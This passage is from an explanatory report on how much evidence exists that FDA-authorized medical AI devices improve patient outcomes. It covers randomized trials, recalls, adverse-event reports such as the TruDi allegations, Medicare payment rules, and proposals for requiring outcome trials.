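Trials with a patient outcome as their main measure are rare across clinical AI, not just among FDA-authorized devices. In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, the cardiologist Eric Topol recounts that just before the ECG trial came out, he had reviewed all 88 published randomized trials of medical AI, and none had death as its primary endpoint.

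Cardiology now has the most evidence. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) found 31 randomized trials, 22 of which reported a significant benefit on the primary endpoint. Most of those endpoints were intermediate measures, such as procedure time or the number of new diagnoses. All six trials that measured procedure time found that AI reduced it.

Only three of the 31 had what the reviewers call a hard clinical endpoint, and all three reported a benefit:

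- **ECG warnings:** fewer patients died within 90 days in the Taiwanese trial.
- **Stroke care:** in a Chinese trial with 21,603 patients, those whose doctors used decision support software had about a quarter fewer strokes, heart attacks and deaths from vascular disease over three months.
- **Heart procedures:** in a trial with 357 patients, AI that guided doctors in destroying small areas of heart tissue reduced the return of atrial fibrillation within a year.

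These results are encouraging, but they come from only three trials, and investigators and journals are more likely to publish successes than failures. Ong and colleagues also pooled three trials of image-based decision support and found 26% fewer major cardiovascular events, or about 11 fewer per 1,000 patients, but the result was no longer statistically significant when they left out any one trial. They rated the certainty of this evidence as low and judged only seven of the 31 trials to have a low risk of bias.

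In *Benefits and harms associated with the use of AI-related algorithmic decision-making systems*, Wilhelm, Steckelberg and Rebitschek (2024) included only preregistered studies that measured outcomes relevant to patients. From 2,581 records, they found 18 randomized trials and one other study. Twelve of the 19 reported a benefit. In one trial with a low risk of bias, 9.0% of patients died in hospital with AI support, compared with 21.3% without it. But half of the 19 studies had fewer than about 250 patients, and small trials that find a benefit often overestimate it. Only eight of the 19 reported whether patients had been harmed, and none of those eight found an increase in harm.

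Their definition is also broader than the PLOS team's. It includes length of hospital stay, and it doesn't require the outcome to be the study's primary endpoint. Their 19 studies therefore include the Houston stroke trial, which the PLOS team would have treated as a process study.

A more recent review seems more encouraging. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) found positive results in 40 of 54 randomized trials (74%). However, the reviewers count diagnostic accuracy as a clinical outcome, so a trial could be positive without improving anyone's health. Also, 22 of the 54 trials tested chatbots, coaching apps and similar programs, which have little in common with the radiology software that dominates the FDA's list.

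None of these reviews covers only FDA-authorized devices, so we can't use their percentages to estimate what share of those devices would pass an outcome trial. In general, though, the reviews agree that AI systems "demonstrably change what clinicians do" (*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*), but that there is much less evidence that the systems change what happens to patients.

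### Does every AI device need an outcome trial?

The best defense of the present system is that many devices on the FDA's list don't need an outcome trial and couldn't be usefully tested in one. For example, a hospital may use CT noise-reduction software for patients with cancer, kidney stones, broken bones and chest pain. No single outcome would suit all of them, and in most cases slightly clearer images wouldn't change the treatment. A trial of thousands of patients could therefore find no difference in deaths even if the software were excellent.

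This covers roughly a third of the 1,430 devices on Lee and Youn's list, if we count the 465 general image programs that they couldn't match to one kind of scan. The true share is probably higher, because programs that outline organs on CT scans or measure the heart on ultrasound also count, but they use a specific kind of scan and so would not be among the 465. On this estimate, it is unreasonable to treat all 1,357 devices in the PLOS study as missing an outcome trial they should have had.

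The objection doesn't excuse these products from a relevant accuracy test. In the earlier study of low-dose CT, readers rated the AI images slightly higher but missed more liver metastases on them. The maker of such software should have to show that doctors can still find disease on the images, even though it doesn't have to measure the effect on deaths.

### Where accuracy is enough

Accuracy is usually enough to indicate that software will benefit patients when it replaces a method already shown to benefit them and gives nearly the same results, because the earlier evidence still applies. That evidence may not apply if the software finds different patients, or if the benefit depends on doctors changing what they do.

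| What the software does | What its maker should show |
|---|---|
| Reconstructs or enhances images | Doctors find disease at least as well as on standard images |
| Outlines organs, for example to plan radiotherapy | The outlines differ from experts' no more than experts' differ from each other |
| Takes an established measurement | Close agreement with the standard method, especially near the cutoffs for treatment |
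| Flags urgent scans | Patients get treatment sooner, if trials have already shown that faster treatment helps |
| Finds disease that doctors would otherwise miss | Patients benefit from the extra diagnoses |
| Predicts illness or death | Patients do better when doctors know the prediction |

A randomized trial of an AI device that takes a measurement can be useful even if it doesn't track patients' health. One trial in the review by Ong and colleagues, covering more than 3,000 ultrasound exams, tested AI for making the initial estimate of how well the heart was pumping. The initial estimate was revised about 10 percentage points less often with AI than without it. Doctors already base treatment on this measurement, so a more reliable way of taking it doesn't require new proof that the treatments work.

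The same review includes a UK trial with 2,213 patients in which AI helped doctors interpret stress tests of the heart, the task for which the FDA cleared EchoGo Pro. The researchers wanted to show that doctors with AI were at least as good as those without it at deciding who needed an invasive examination of the coronary arteries, but the trial did not establish this.

For triage software, time to treatment can be measured in place of health outcomes when it is well established that earlier treatment improves them, as it is for removing clots after a stroke. Requiring every maker of stroke triage software to prove this again would be wasteful. But each maker should have to show that its software leads to earlier treatment, and testing how fast the software sends alerts doesn't show that. The CT program's maker would also need evidence that earlier treatment helps patients with the kinds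 of bleeding the program flags.

Software that finds extra disease needs stronger evidence, because the cases it adds, such as the 76 extra cancers in MASAI, may be milder than those in earlier treatment trials. IDx-DR is a simpler case because it brings a recognized eye test to people who might otherwise go without one. A clinic could check whether patients who test positive see an eye doctor, without waiting years to learn who loses their sight.

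The case for an outcome trial is strongest for devices that make predictions. A risk score helps patients only if doctors can do something useful with it, and its accuracy doesn't measure whether they can. This applies to Sepsis ImmunoScore, Allix5 and software that warns of a patient's decline. In both Taiwanese trials, doctors received new information from an ordinary ECG, but only one trial found fewer deaths.

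## What has gone wrong with AI devices after authorization?

About one in 20 AI devices has been recalled, and the FDA has received reports of injuries and a few deaths involving some of them. In most of these cases, nobody has established that the AI was at fault. Wrong diagnoses seldom appear in the FDA's records, although they are the failure one would most expect from diagnostic software.

### What a recall means

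A recall is an action by the maker, usually voluntary, to correct a device that violates FDA law or remove it from the market, as *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) explains. For software, the correction may be an update that a hospital installs while it keeps using the product. The FDA grades recalls by risk, but numbers them in the opposite direction from device classes. A Class I recall is the most serious, and a Class III recall covers a product that is "not likely to cause any health problem or injury", according to Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*

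A recall of an AI device may have nothing to do with its AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports 113 recalls of 40 devices. About three-quarters of the recalls involved software, and some of those faults could have led to a wrong diagnosis. For example, images could appear flipped, or a program could bring up another patient's scan for comparison. But other recalls involved grease that left spots on head images and a probe handle that could crack.

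### How many AI devices have had recalls?

The most widely cited count is from *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025). In November 2024, the team matched the 950 devices on the FDA's list with the agency's recall database and found that 60 (6.3%) had at least one recall. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers. But other teams using slightly different lists got similar results, with recalls for 40 of 691 devices (5.8%) in the review mentioned earlier and 43 of 903 (4.8%) in the one by Windecker and colleagues.

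The 60 devices had 182 recall events between them. Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a device with a recall number, so a single fault that affected three products could count three times. They sorted the events by the cause the maker gave:

| Cause | Recall events | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
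| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

The first group would include both algorithm errors and sensor calibration errors, so the table doesn't show how many recalls were due to AI.

Of the 182 events, 79 (43%) came within 12 months of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. Part of the reason may be that many AI devices are new, and a device cleared in early 2024 could only have had an early recall by that November. But recalls still tended to come early when the researchers allowed for the devices' different ages. By that estimate, 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, another 3.1% in the next two years, and 1.7% in the two years after that, so the yearly rate fell from 3.4% to about 1.6% and then 0.9%.

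The 43% reflects how early recalls came, not how many devices were recalled. A Reuters investigation, reprinted as Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), compared it with "the recall rate of all devices", which gave the impression that AI devices have twice as many recalls as other devices. The review of 691 devices concluded that AI devices had a lower recall rate than other 510(k) devices, although older products have had more time to accumulate recalls.

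### Do untested devices have more recalls?

Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation were more likely to have a recall, with an odds ratio of 2.8 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 4% of the validated devices had a recall, that ratio would mean about 10% of the others did. Lee and colleagues counted tests on archived data as validation, so they weren't comparing devices with and without a trial. Recalls of devices without reported validation were also larger, averaging about 12,200 units compared with 6,500, but the sizes varied so much that a few very large recalls may account for the difference.

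The link with company type was stronger. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events and 99% of the recalled units. The odds ratio for recall was 5.9 (2.4 to 14.6) for their devices compared with those of private companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may be pushing public companies to launch products too soon, but say the idea needs further study.

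A simpler explanation could account for much of both findings. Large public companies make scanners and other equipment, which can break in ways that software can't, and they sell more units, so more customers can notice a fault. Lee and colleagues adjusted for medical specialty and for whether the FDA cleared the device in 2020 or later, but not for whether the product included hardware.

Ren and colleagues found that recalls were much more common among products with hardware. Of 239 products that combined software with a physical device, 29 (12.1%) had a recall, compared with 14 of 664 standalone programs (2.1%). This difference alone could make devices without a clinical study seem more prone to recall, if more of them include hardware. Suppose 60 of 100 combined products and 20 of 100 standalone programs lack a clinical study, and each group has the recall rate above. About 9.6% of the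 products without a study would have a recall, compared with 5.4% of those with one, even if the studies prevented no recalls.

The data from Ren and colleagues fit this pattern. Before adjustment, 7.8% of devices without a clinical study had a recall, compared with 2.6% of devices with one. Their statistical model adjusts for hardware and many other factors. For a typical radiology product that combines hardware and software and has no reported problems, it estimates a first-year recall risk of 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one. The uncertainty ranges (1.2% to 12.7% with a study, 1.6% to 16.8% without) are too wide to rule out no difference.

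Even so, the model may miss a real effect of poor testing, because it also adjusts for the kinds of problems users reported after sale. If poor testing leads to those problems, and the problems lead to recalls, adjusting for them removes part of that effect from the estimate.

These studies show that recalls and missing evidence tend to occur together, but not that a trial would have prevented the recalls. To get closer to an answer, researchers would need to compare similar products, such as stroke triage programs with and without a prospective study, and adjust for how many hospitals used each one.

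### Who reports problems to the FDA?

The FDA keeps reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). A manufacturer must report a malfunction only if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* notes that reporting is voluntary for individual clinicians and patients. It adds that device names have no AI-specific codes, so its researchers had to search for relevant reports partly by hand.

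This helps explain why published counts of reports about AI devices differ so much:

| Analysis | Reports | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues | 943, from 2010 to 2023 | 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries, 2 deaths |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 489, about 36 devices | 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries, 1 death |
| Macquarie University | 266, over six years | Harm to patients in 16% |
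| Reuters (Tuoi Tre News) | At least 1,401, from 2021 to October 2025 | Software, algorithm or programming problems in at least 115 |

Two products account for 594 of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues analyzed. One is bioMérieux's system for identifying microbes grown from patients' samples, and the other is DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor. Neither is much like the radiology software that makes up most of the FDA's list. Babic and colleagues caution that the two companies may be unusually careful about reporting.

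The database doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate an injury rate from it. Publicity can also increase the number of reports without any change in the device, a problem that *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* calls "stimulated reporting".

### Why a report doesn't establish the cause

A MAUDE report records that someone connected an event with a device. Both deaths in Babic and colleagues' data involved users of the Dario glucose monitor. In one case, the family later said the death was unrelated to the device. In the other, the user had many health problems, and nothing suggested that the device was involved. Under FDA rules, a report should be classified as a death only if the reporter thinks the device caused or may have caused it, so both reports were probably misclassified.

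Another report concerned HeartFlow's analysis of the heart's arteries. A patient who had received a negative result later developed serious chest pain, and needed an urgent procedure after a further scan showed that the first result was wrong. HeartFlow investigated and attributed the mistake to one of its human analysts rather than the software, a distinction that matters when measuring how often AI causes injuries.

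Many reports don't contain enough information to settle such questions. All 943 lacked the location of the event, and 73% didn't indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on all kinds of device.

The reports can still help identify what kinds of things go wrong. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* summarizes an analysis of 266 reports, in which 82% of the events involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed. Only 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms, so a maker could improve its algorithm's accuracy and leave most of these problems unsolved. Problems with how people used the devices were more common in the events that harmed patients.

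### Why wrong diagnoses seldom appear

Suppose the program that looks for bleeding on head CT scans fails to flag a bleed. If the radiologist sees it anyway, the patient isn't harmed and nobody has much reason to file a report. If the radiologist misses it too, the hospital may not find out for days, if ever. If it does, staff may blame the radiologist, who was responsible for reading the scan.

It also isn't clear that the program malfunctioned. Its maker told the FDA that it finds 90% of bleeds, so it is expected to miss one in ten. Babic and colleagues describe a similar case, in which software estimates an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. One in five such patients should be healthy, so that case isn't an error. If only 30 of 100 patients given the 80% estimate had the disease, the estimate would clearly be wrong, but no single case would show it.

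Software that doctors stop using because it isn't helpful won't generate reports either, and neither will most false positives, as the FDA pointed out when it denied Harrison.ai's petition.

### The TruDi navigation system

The most serious allegations about AI in surgery concern TruDi, a system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, the Johnson & Johnson unit that made TruDi at the time, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. Reuters found that the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury during the about three years TruDi was on the market before then. Since then, the FDA has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

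At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to these reports. Most of the reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. In one case a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One alleges that Acclarent added AI partly as a marketing tool and accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations, so the two cases provide little evidence of how the system worked for other surgeons.

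Acclarent denies the allegations and says in court filings that it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and TruDi or its AI. It said the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. In February 2026, the parties to a federal lawsuit over AI-guided surgery in Fort Worth, apparently one of these two, were still arguing over access to evidence, according to Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026).

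The increase from eight reports to at least 100 justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that AI made TruDi more dangerous. More surgeons may have been using the system, and the lawsuits may have prompted more reports. It is also unclear whether the AI was involved in tracking instruments. Acclarent said the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Most of the reported errors concerned the location of the instruments, which may depend on a different part of the system.

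Two recalls show that TruDi could give a wrong position without any fault in its AI. In July 2024, Integra recalled 265 suction instruments because incorrect calibration could make the screen show the tip in the wrong place (RegDataLab's *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024)). In October 2025, it recalled 1,198 adapters because some combinations of parts might make the system less accurate than specified (RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025)). Neither notice mentions AI. The recalls don't explain the two strokes, which happened in 2022 and 2023, but they make it harder to assume that AI caused the other errors.

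Investigators would need the system's logs from each operation to check whether the AI feature was in use. They would also need the number of operations before and after the change to check whether errors per operation increased.

Reuters also described less serious reports about other devices. One alleged that Sonio Detect, which helps analyze ultrasound images of fetuses, labeled body parts wrongly. Its owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety issue. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said that its device had missed only one, that no patient was harmed, and that some of the incidents came from problems displaying data. It declined to explain fully what happened in each case.

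### The Epic Sepsis Model and Watson for Oncology

Lunde and co-authors give two other examples of AI that performed badly in hospitals. The first is a sepsis warning model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. They report that more than half of US hospitals used the model and that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and generated alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

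Epic's model flagged 18% of patients and caught 33% of the sepsis cases, less than twice the 18% that flagging the same number of patients at random would be expected to catch. If 70 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis, the model would flag 180 patients and only about 23 of them would have the condition, so roughly seven out of eight alerts would be false.

The second example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Its recommendations matched doctors' decisions in only 33% of cases in Denmark and 12% of stomach cancer cases in China. These figures don't show whether patients did worse. When Watson and a doctor disagreed, either could have been right, and doctors in different countries may have different drugs available or follow different guidelines. But a hospital would have little use for software whose advice its doctors usually rejected.

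Each example is good evidence about the 510(k) process only if the FDA cleared the product. Lunde and co-authors write that hospitals adopted Watson "after FDA clearance", but cite no submission number or FDA document, so the clearance is unconfirmed. Some software that advises doctors on treatment falls outside the legal definition of a device, so the FDA never reviews it.

They don't claim that the FDA authorized Epic's model, and indirect evidence suggests it had not done so by early 2024. That year, the FDA granted the De Novo request for Sepsis ImmunoScore. If it had already cleared Epic's model for a similar use, ImmunoScore's maker could probably have named that model as the predicate.

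If the FDA reviewed neither product, both are examples of what can happen when hospitals adopt software without an independent check. They would support the case for more FDA review, but they wouldn't be evidence that its existing review had failed.

### How much harm could go unseen?

Few injuries have been documented compared with the number of AI devices in use, but MAUDE reports can't show how many of those injuries AI caused. The different counts overlap, so they can't be added together. *From model failure to system harm* notes that the literature contains no single estimate of AI-related harm that accounts for how often the devices are used.

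Some harm will almost certainly go unreported. At the US facilities that adopted the older mammography software, false alarms and biopsies rose with almost no increase in cancers found. A woman who has an unnecessary biopsy after a false alarm has no reason to think a device malfunctioned. Fenton and colleagues found the pattern only by comparing results across hundreds of thousands of mammograms.

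A loss of accuracy could be just as hard to see. In the earlier example, when the CT program's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it missed five more bleeds a year at one hospital. Across 100 such hospitals, it would miss 500 more a year. If radiologists caught 450 of those, they would still miss the other 50. That averages one extra patient per hospital every two years, too few for any one hospital to notice a trend.

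The FDA also has fewer specialists to look for such problems. Its main group of AI scientists, who tested whether algorithms became less accurate over time, lost about 15 of its 40 members in early 2025, according to people at the agency who spoke to Reuters.

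## Why do makers rarely run outcome trials once a device is on sale?

A maker whose AI device is already on sale usually has little to gain from an outcome trial. Medicare seldom changes what it pays for a device because of a good result, and a bad result could drive customers away.

Lunde and co-authors, who ran the August 2026 study, also blame incentives. They argue that investors value AI start-ups more for reaching milestones such as FDA clearance than for showing clinical benefit, and that insurers then cover cleared devices "regardless of outcomes evidence". They didn't measure or rank these pressures, and their claim about insurers is only partly right.

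### How Medicare pays for AI

Medicare is the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. It doesn't have to pay for a device just because the FDA has authorized it, since the law limits coverage to care that is "reasonable and necessary". The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, also decides whether to pay separately for a service or have the hospital cover it out of a larger payment.

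Medicare generally pays a hospital a fixed amount for an inpatient stay, based on the patient's diagnosis and how ill the patient is. If the maker of the program that looks for bleeding on head CT scans charges $5 a scan, the hospital pays the $5 out of that amount. Similarly, when CMS packages software into the price of an outpatient scan, the hospital doesn't have to show CMS that the software works, but it receives nothing extra for using it.

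CMS does pay separately for some outpatient software. In 2026 it pays $950.50 for a software analysis of plaque in the coronary arteries, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025). A hospital needs a procedure code to bill for such a service. The American Medical Association issues temporary codes for newer services and permanent codes for established ones. It wants published evidence of efficacy before issuing a permanent code, but that evidence doesn't have to come from an outcome trial.

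CMS has never had a general policy for pricing this software. *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026) explains that CMS's payment systems are designed around staff time, equipment and supplies. Hospitals, however, may pay for an algorithm by subscription or per use. A fee for each use could also encourage hospitals to run the software more often than patients need.

In July 2026, CMS proposed an interim policy for 2027 that would group 36 procedure codes as "Software as a Medical Service". CMS already pays separately for 21 of them and would keep those payments close to 2026 rates. *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*, from the trade publisher Becker's, describes this as the agency's first attempt at a standard payment structure for such software. But the trade site MedDeviceGuide points out that being in the group doesn't guarantee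 separate payment, and CMS proposed to leave some of the codes packaged or unpaid.

CMS finalized its 2027 outpatient rule on November 3, softening its most disputed policies but leaving them largely intact, according to *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* (Muoio, 2026). It is unconfirmed whether CMS adopted the software proposal. The 2026 rules apply until the end of December either way.

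### An add-on payment for Aidoc

Medicare can also pay a hospital extra for using a costly new technology during an inpatient stay. Aidoc's triage program for body CT, apparently the one described earlier, has qualified since October 1, 2026. The hospital can receive up to $137.53 a case, or 65% of the program's average cost, according to a summary titled *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System Final Rule*. That implies an average cost of about $212.

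Aidoc applied through an "alternative pathway" for devices with an FDA breakthrough designation. The *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) from HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers, explains that CMS accepted this designation as a proxy for being new and a substantial clinical improvement. Aidoc therefore had to show that its program was costly enough to qualify, but not that patients did better with it.

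The cost per patient of subscription software is hard to establish because it depends on how many patients the hospital uses it on. If a hospital pays $212,000 a year, each case costs $212 with 1,000 patients but $106 with 2,000. CMS asked for comments on how to handle subscriptions and is still considering the problem.

After CMS set aside ineligible and withdrawn applications for 2027, 22 remained on the alternative pathway and eight on the traditional pathway, where applicants have to show substantial clinical improvement. These figures cover every kind of technology, not just AI.

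### Does payment follow clearance?

The Aidoc decision is good evidence for the claim by Lunde and co-authors, because CMS agreed to pay extra for a cleared device without proof of better outcomes. But the decision isn't typical. The FDA's list has 1,614 entries, and the proposed software group has 36 codes. One code can cover several products, but even with ten products per code, the group would cover fewer than a quarter of the entries. Most of the rest probably bring hospitals no separate payment from Medicare.

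Private insurers set their own coverage policies and can refuse to pay for a cleared device they consider unproven. A refusal gives the maker a reason to produce better evidence, though the insurer may accept weaker evidence than an outcome trial would provide.

Payment still does little to encourage such trials, because a successful one would often leave the amount unchanged:

| How Medicare pays | What the maker or hospital needs beyond FDA authorization | Would a successful outcome trial raise the payment? |
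|---|---|---|
| Within the price of a scan or stay | Nothing specific to the software | No, unless CMS created a separate payment |
| Separate outpatient payment | A procedure code, a price and coverage | Not directly, but insurers might cover more patients |
| Inpatient add-on, alternative pathway | Breakthrough designation and high cost | No |
| Inpatient add-on, traditional pathway | Newness, high cost and substantial clinical improvement | It could help the maker qualify |

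If a trial showed that the CT program prevented disability, Medicare would still pay the hospital the same amount for the stay. The hospital might buy the program anyway to help its patients or to save staff time, but a maker can demonstrate a time saving with a much smaller study.

### Linking payment to benefit

CMS has decided to close the alternative pathway. ACR's *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change* reports that every applicant for an inpatient add-on payment will have to demonstrate substantial clinical improvement, starting with applications for fiscal year 2028. CMS is making the same change to its extra outpatient payments for new devices. The agency was concerned that it had not been evaluating these technologies closely enough.

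This gives makers a stronger reason to collect evidence, but not necessarily from an outcome trial. In 2020, CMS approved an add-on payment of up to $1,040 a case for ContaCT, Viz.ai's stroke software, through the traditional pathway, several months before the Houston trial of the software began. If CMS keeps accepting evidence of faster treatment, makers of triage software may not need to measure deaths or disability. That would be reasonable for stroke software, since other trials have shown that faster treatment helps.

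CMS is trying a different approach in a program called ACCESS, which pays for technology-supported care of chronic diseases. Discoveries in Health Policy reports that participants receive the full payment only if patients reach measurable health goals. However, patients who reach a goal might have improved without the software, and software that flags urgent scans doesn't fit a program for chronic care.

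A third option is coverage with evidence development, in which Medicare pays for a treatment or test only if patients join an approved study or registry. CMS has used it for heart valve replacement through a blood vessel. In June 2026, CMS proposed extending coverage to patients with severe valve disease but no symptoms if they enrolled in an approved study (Kelly, 2026, *CMS proposes Medicare coverage expansion for TAVR*). A vendor, Circle Cardiovascular Imaging (2026), announced in September that CMS had finalized the coverage, but it is unconfirmed whether the final version kept the study requirement.

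CMS could do the same for coronary plaque software by paying the $950.50 only for patients in a study that tracks heart attacks. It would have to require a comparison group, because a registry of patients who all had the analysis couldn't show what would have happened without it. This wouldn't work for the CT program, because Medicare doesn't pay for the program separately and so has no payment to withhold.

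Lunde and co-authors want CMS and private insurers to go further and tie payment for AI devices to demonstrated benefit. The government also wants hospitals to adopt AI faster. In December 2025, the US health department asked how to keep slow payment decisions from holding back useful tools. Strictly requiring outcome trials would delay many of those tools.

### Who gains when one maker pays for a trial?

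Suppose the CT program's maker spends $10 million on a trial and shows that fewer patients end up disabled. Hospitals then buy more programs of this kind, which brings the five companies that make them an extra $20 million in profit. If they share it equally, each gets $4 million. The maker that ran the trial is then $6 million worse off, while its four rivals each gain $4 million without paying for the trial.

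The trial could also benefit competitors. If it persuaded CMS to pay separately, competitors could generally use the same procedure code, because a code usually covers a type of service. Doctors might also assume that similar programs work equally well. A competitor could name the CT program as its predicate and match its accuracy without repeating the trial.

The predicate is probably the least important of these. A competitor could already win clearance by comparing its product with an older, untested program, so the trial gives the competitor little regulatory help. The 2024 clearances also showed that companies don't all rely on the same few well-tested predicates.

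Indirect evidence suggests that competition makes it hard to recover the cost of a trial. Shermatov, Robin and Geuna (2026), in *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry*, linked FDA records to companies' finances and found that companies that brought AI devices to market had higher output per worker. The advantage grew with each new device. The effect on profit margins was weaker and disappeared in some analyses. The economists think new competitors are pushing prices down. They didn't study spending on trials, so their results are consistent with the free-rider explanation but don't confirm it.

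Makers also risk a disappointing result. The UK stethoscope trial, for example, found no overall benefit. A company that gets such a result before launch can still change its product or plans, but after launch the same result gives existing customers a reason to cancel.

Some makers take the risk anyway. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 registered trials in the August 2026 study, so they must have sponsored at least one of the three with a patient-centered endpoint. HeartFlow, whose software estimates blood flow in the coronary arteries from a CT scan, paid for PRECISE, a randomized trial of 2,103 patients with symptoms that suggested heart disease. The main endpoint combined deaths, heart attacks and invasive heart examinations that found no serious blockage. Within about a year, 4.2% of patients had one of these events under a strategy that included HeartFlow's analysis, compared with 11.3%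 under usual testing.

Nearly all of the difference came from fewer unnecessary examinations, not from fewer deaths or heart attacks. The strategy also let low-risk patients put off testing, so the software can't account for all of the difference.

HeartFlow probably had a commercial reason to pay for the trial. Insurers can pay separately for its analysis, so each additional patient brings in revenue, and it had little direct competition when the trial began. CMS set a price for the analysis in 2021, which Discoveries in Health Policy (2021) described as very rare for a service that still had a temporary code. A company would have much less to gain from a trial of a triage program that insurers don't pay for separately and that has a dozen rivals.

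### Cost, size and changing software

Outcome trials can be large, and their cost depends heavily on their design. In the earlier example of Sepsis ImmunoScore, a trial would need about 6,300 patients in each group to detect a fall in deaths from 4.7% to 3.7%. If recruiting and following each patient cost $1,000, an illustrative figure, the total would be $12.6 million. If the hospital's computers instead chose at random which patients' doctors saw the score, and researchers took deaths from existing records, the cost might be $100 a patient, also an illustrative figure, or about $1.3 million in total.

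Lunde and co-authors list other difficulties, such as connecting the software to different hospitals' record systems, training staff and agreeing on how to define outcomes. These are real, but a hospital that buys the software has to connect it and train its staff anyway. Researchers in the Houston stroke trial made use of this by staggering the dates on which hospitals switched on the software. A maker can no longer run this kind of trial once every suitable hospital has the product, because no comparison group remains.

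The software may also change before the trial ends. MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, and its final results appeared in 2026. A maker can release several versions in that time, and a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can let it make some changes without a new FDA submission.

A trial of an older version is still good evidence if the new version is at least as accurate and doctors use it in the same way. In the stethoscope trial, the main problem was that clinicians rarely used the device, which a new algorithm wouldn't have solved. A maker would need new evidence if an update changed which patients the software flagged or what doctors did with the result.

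### What the FDA can order

Under section 522 of the device law, the FDA can order makers to study certain Class II and Class III devices after sale, including those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. Stroke-triage software could qualify because it might miss a stroke. But the FDA generally can't require more than three years of surveillance unless the maker agrees, and the study doesn't have to be randomized or measure whether patients benefit.

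The FDA's best-known orders for studies of devices already on sale followed reports of injury. In 2011 and 2012, for example, it ordered studies of metal-on-metal hip implants and vaginal mesh. AI software is less likely to prompt such an order, because its errors are seldom reported to the FDA as injuries.

The FDA can require further studies as a condition of premarket approval, but very few AI devices have that approval. For cleared devices, the agency can write a study requirement into the special controls instead.

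The FDA has been reluctant to require studies of AI devices after they go on sale, as its 2020 decision on mammography software showed. For breast cancer risk software, it now requires monitoring of the software's performance but not of women's health. These decisions don't show how often the FDA has used section 522 for other AI devices. A researcher could find out by matching the agency's searchable database of section 522 orders against its list of AI devices.

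### What hospitals can ask for

Hospitals can demand evidence that the FDA doesn't require. Lunde and co-authors suggest that hospitals set up AI formularies, modeled on their lists of approved drugs. A committee would check each product against local standards before purchase and track its performance afterwards.

In its contract for the CT program, the hospital could also require a test on its own archived scans, notice of every new version, and a lower price if patients with bleeding don't get treated sooner. If enough hospitals also asked for an outcome trial of the exact product, a maker that ran one would win sales that its rivals couldn't, which would reduce the free-rider problem.

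One hospital has little bargaining power, though, and too few patients to measure outcomes alone. Suppose 20% of patients with bleeding die, and the program would reduce this to 15%, a very large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a trial would need about 900 patients with bleeding in each group. A hospital that sees 50 such patients a year would take 36 years to enroll all 1,800, but 20 similar hospitals could do it in less than two. A group of that size could offer the maker a joint contract on the condition that the hospitals start using the program in random order.

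## Which rule changes would produce outcome evidence?

Hospitals and insurers can ask for outcome trials, but only the FDA or Congress can require them of every company that sells a type of device. A rule would produce outcome evidence only if it required someone to compare outcomes for patients whose doctors use the software with those for similar patients whose doctors don't. Most current proposals would instead produce more evidence of the software's accuracy.

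### The three-phase proposal

Lunde and co-authors, who ran the August 2026 study, make the most direct proposal. They want makers to test AI devices in three phases, modeled on drug development:

- **Phase 0, before clearance:** the maker tests the software on existing data from a diverse population and reports the demographics.
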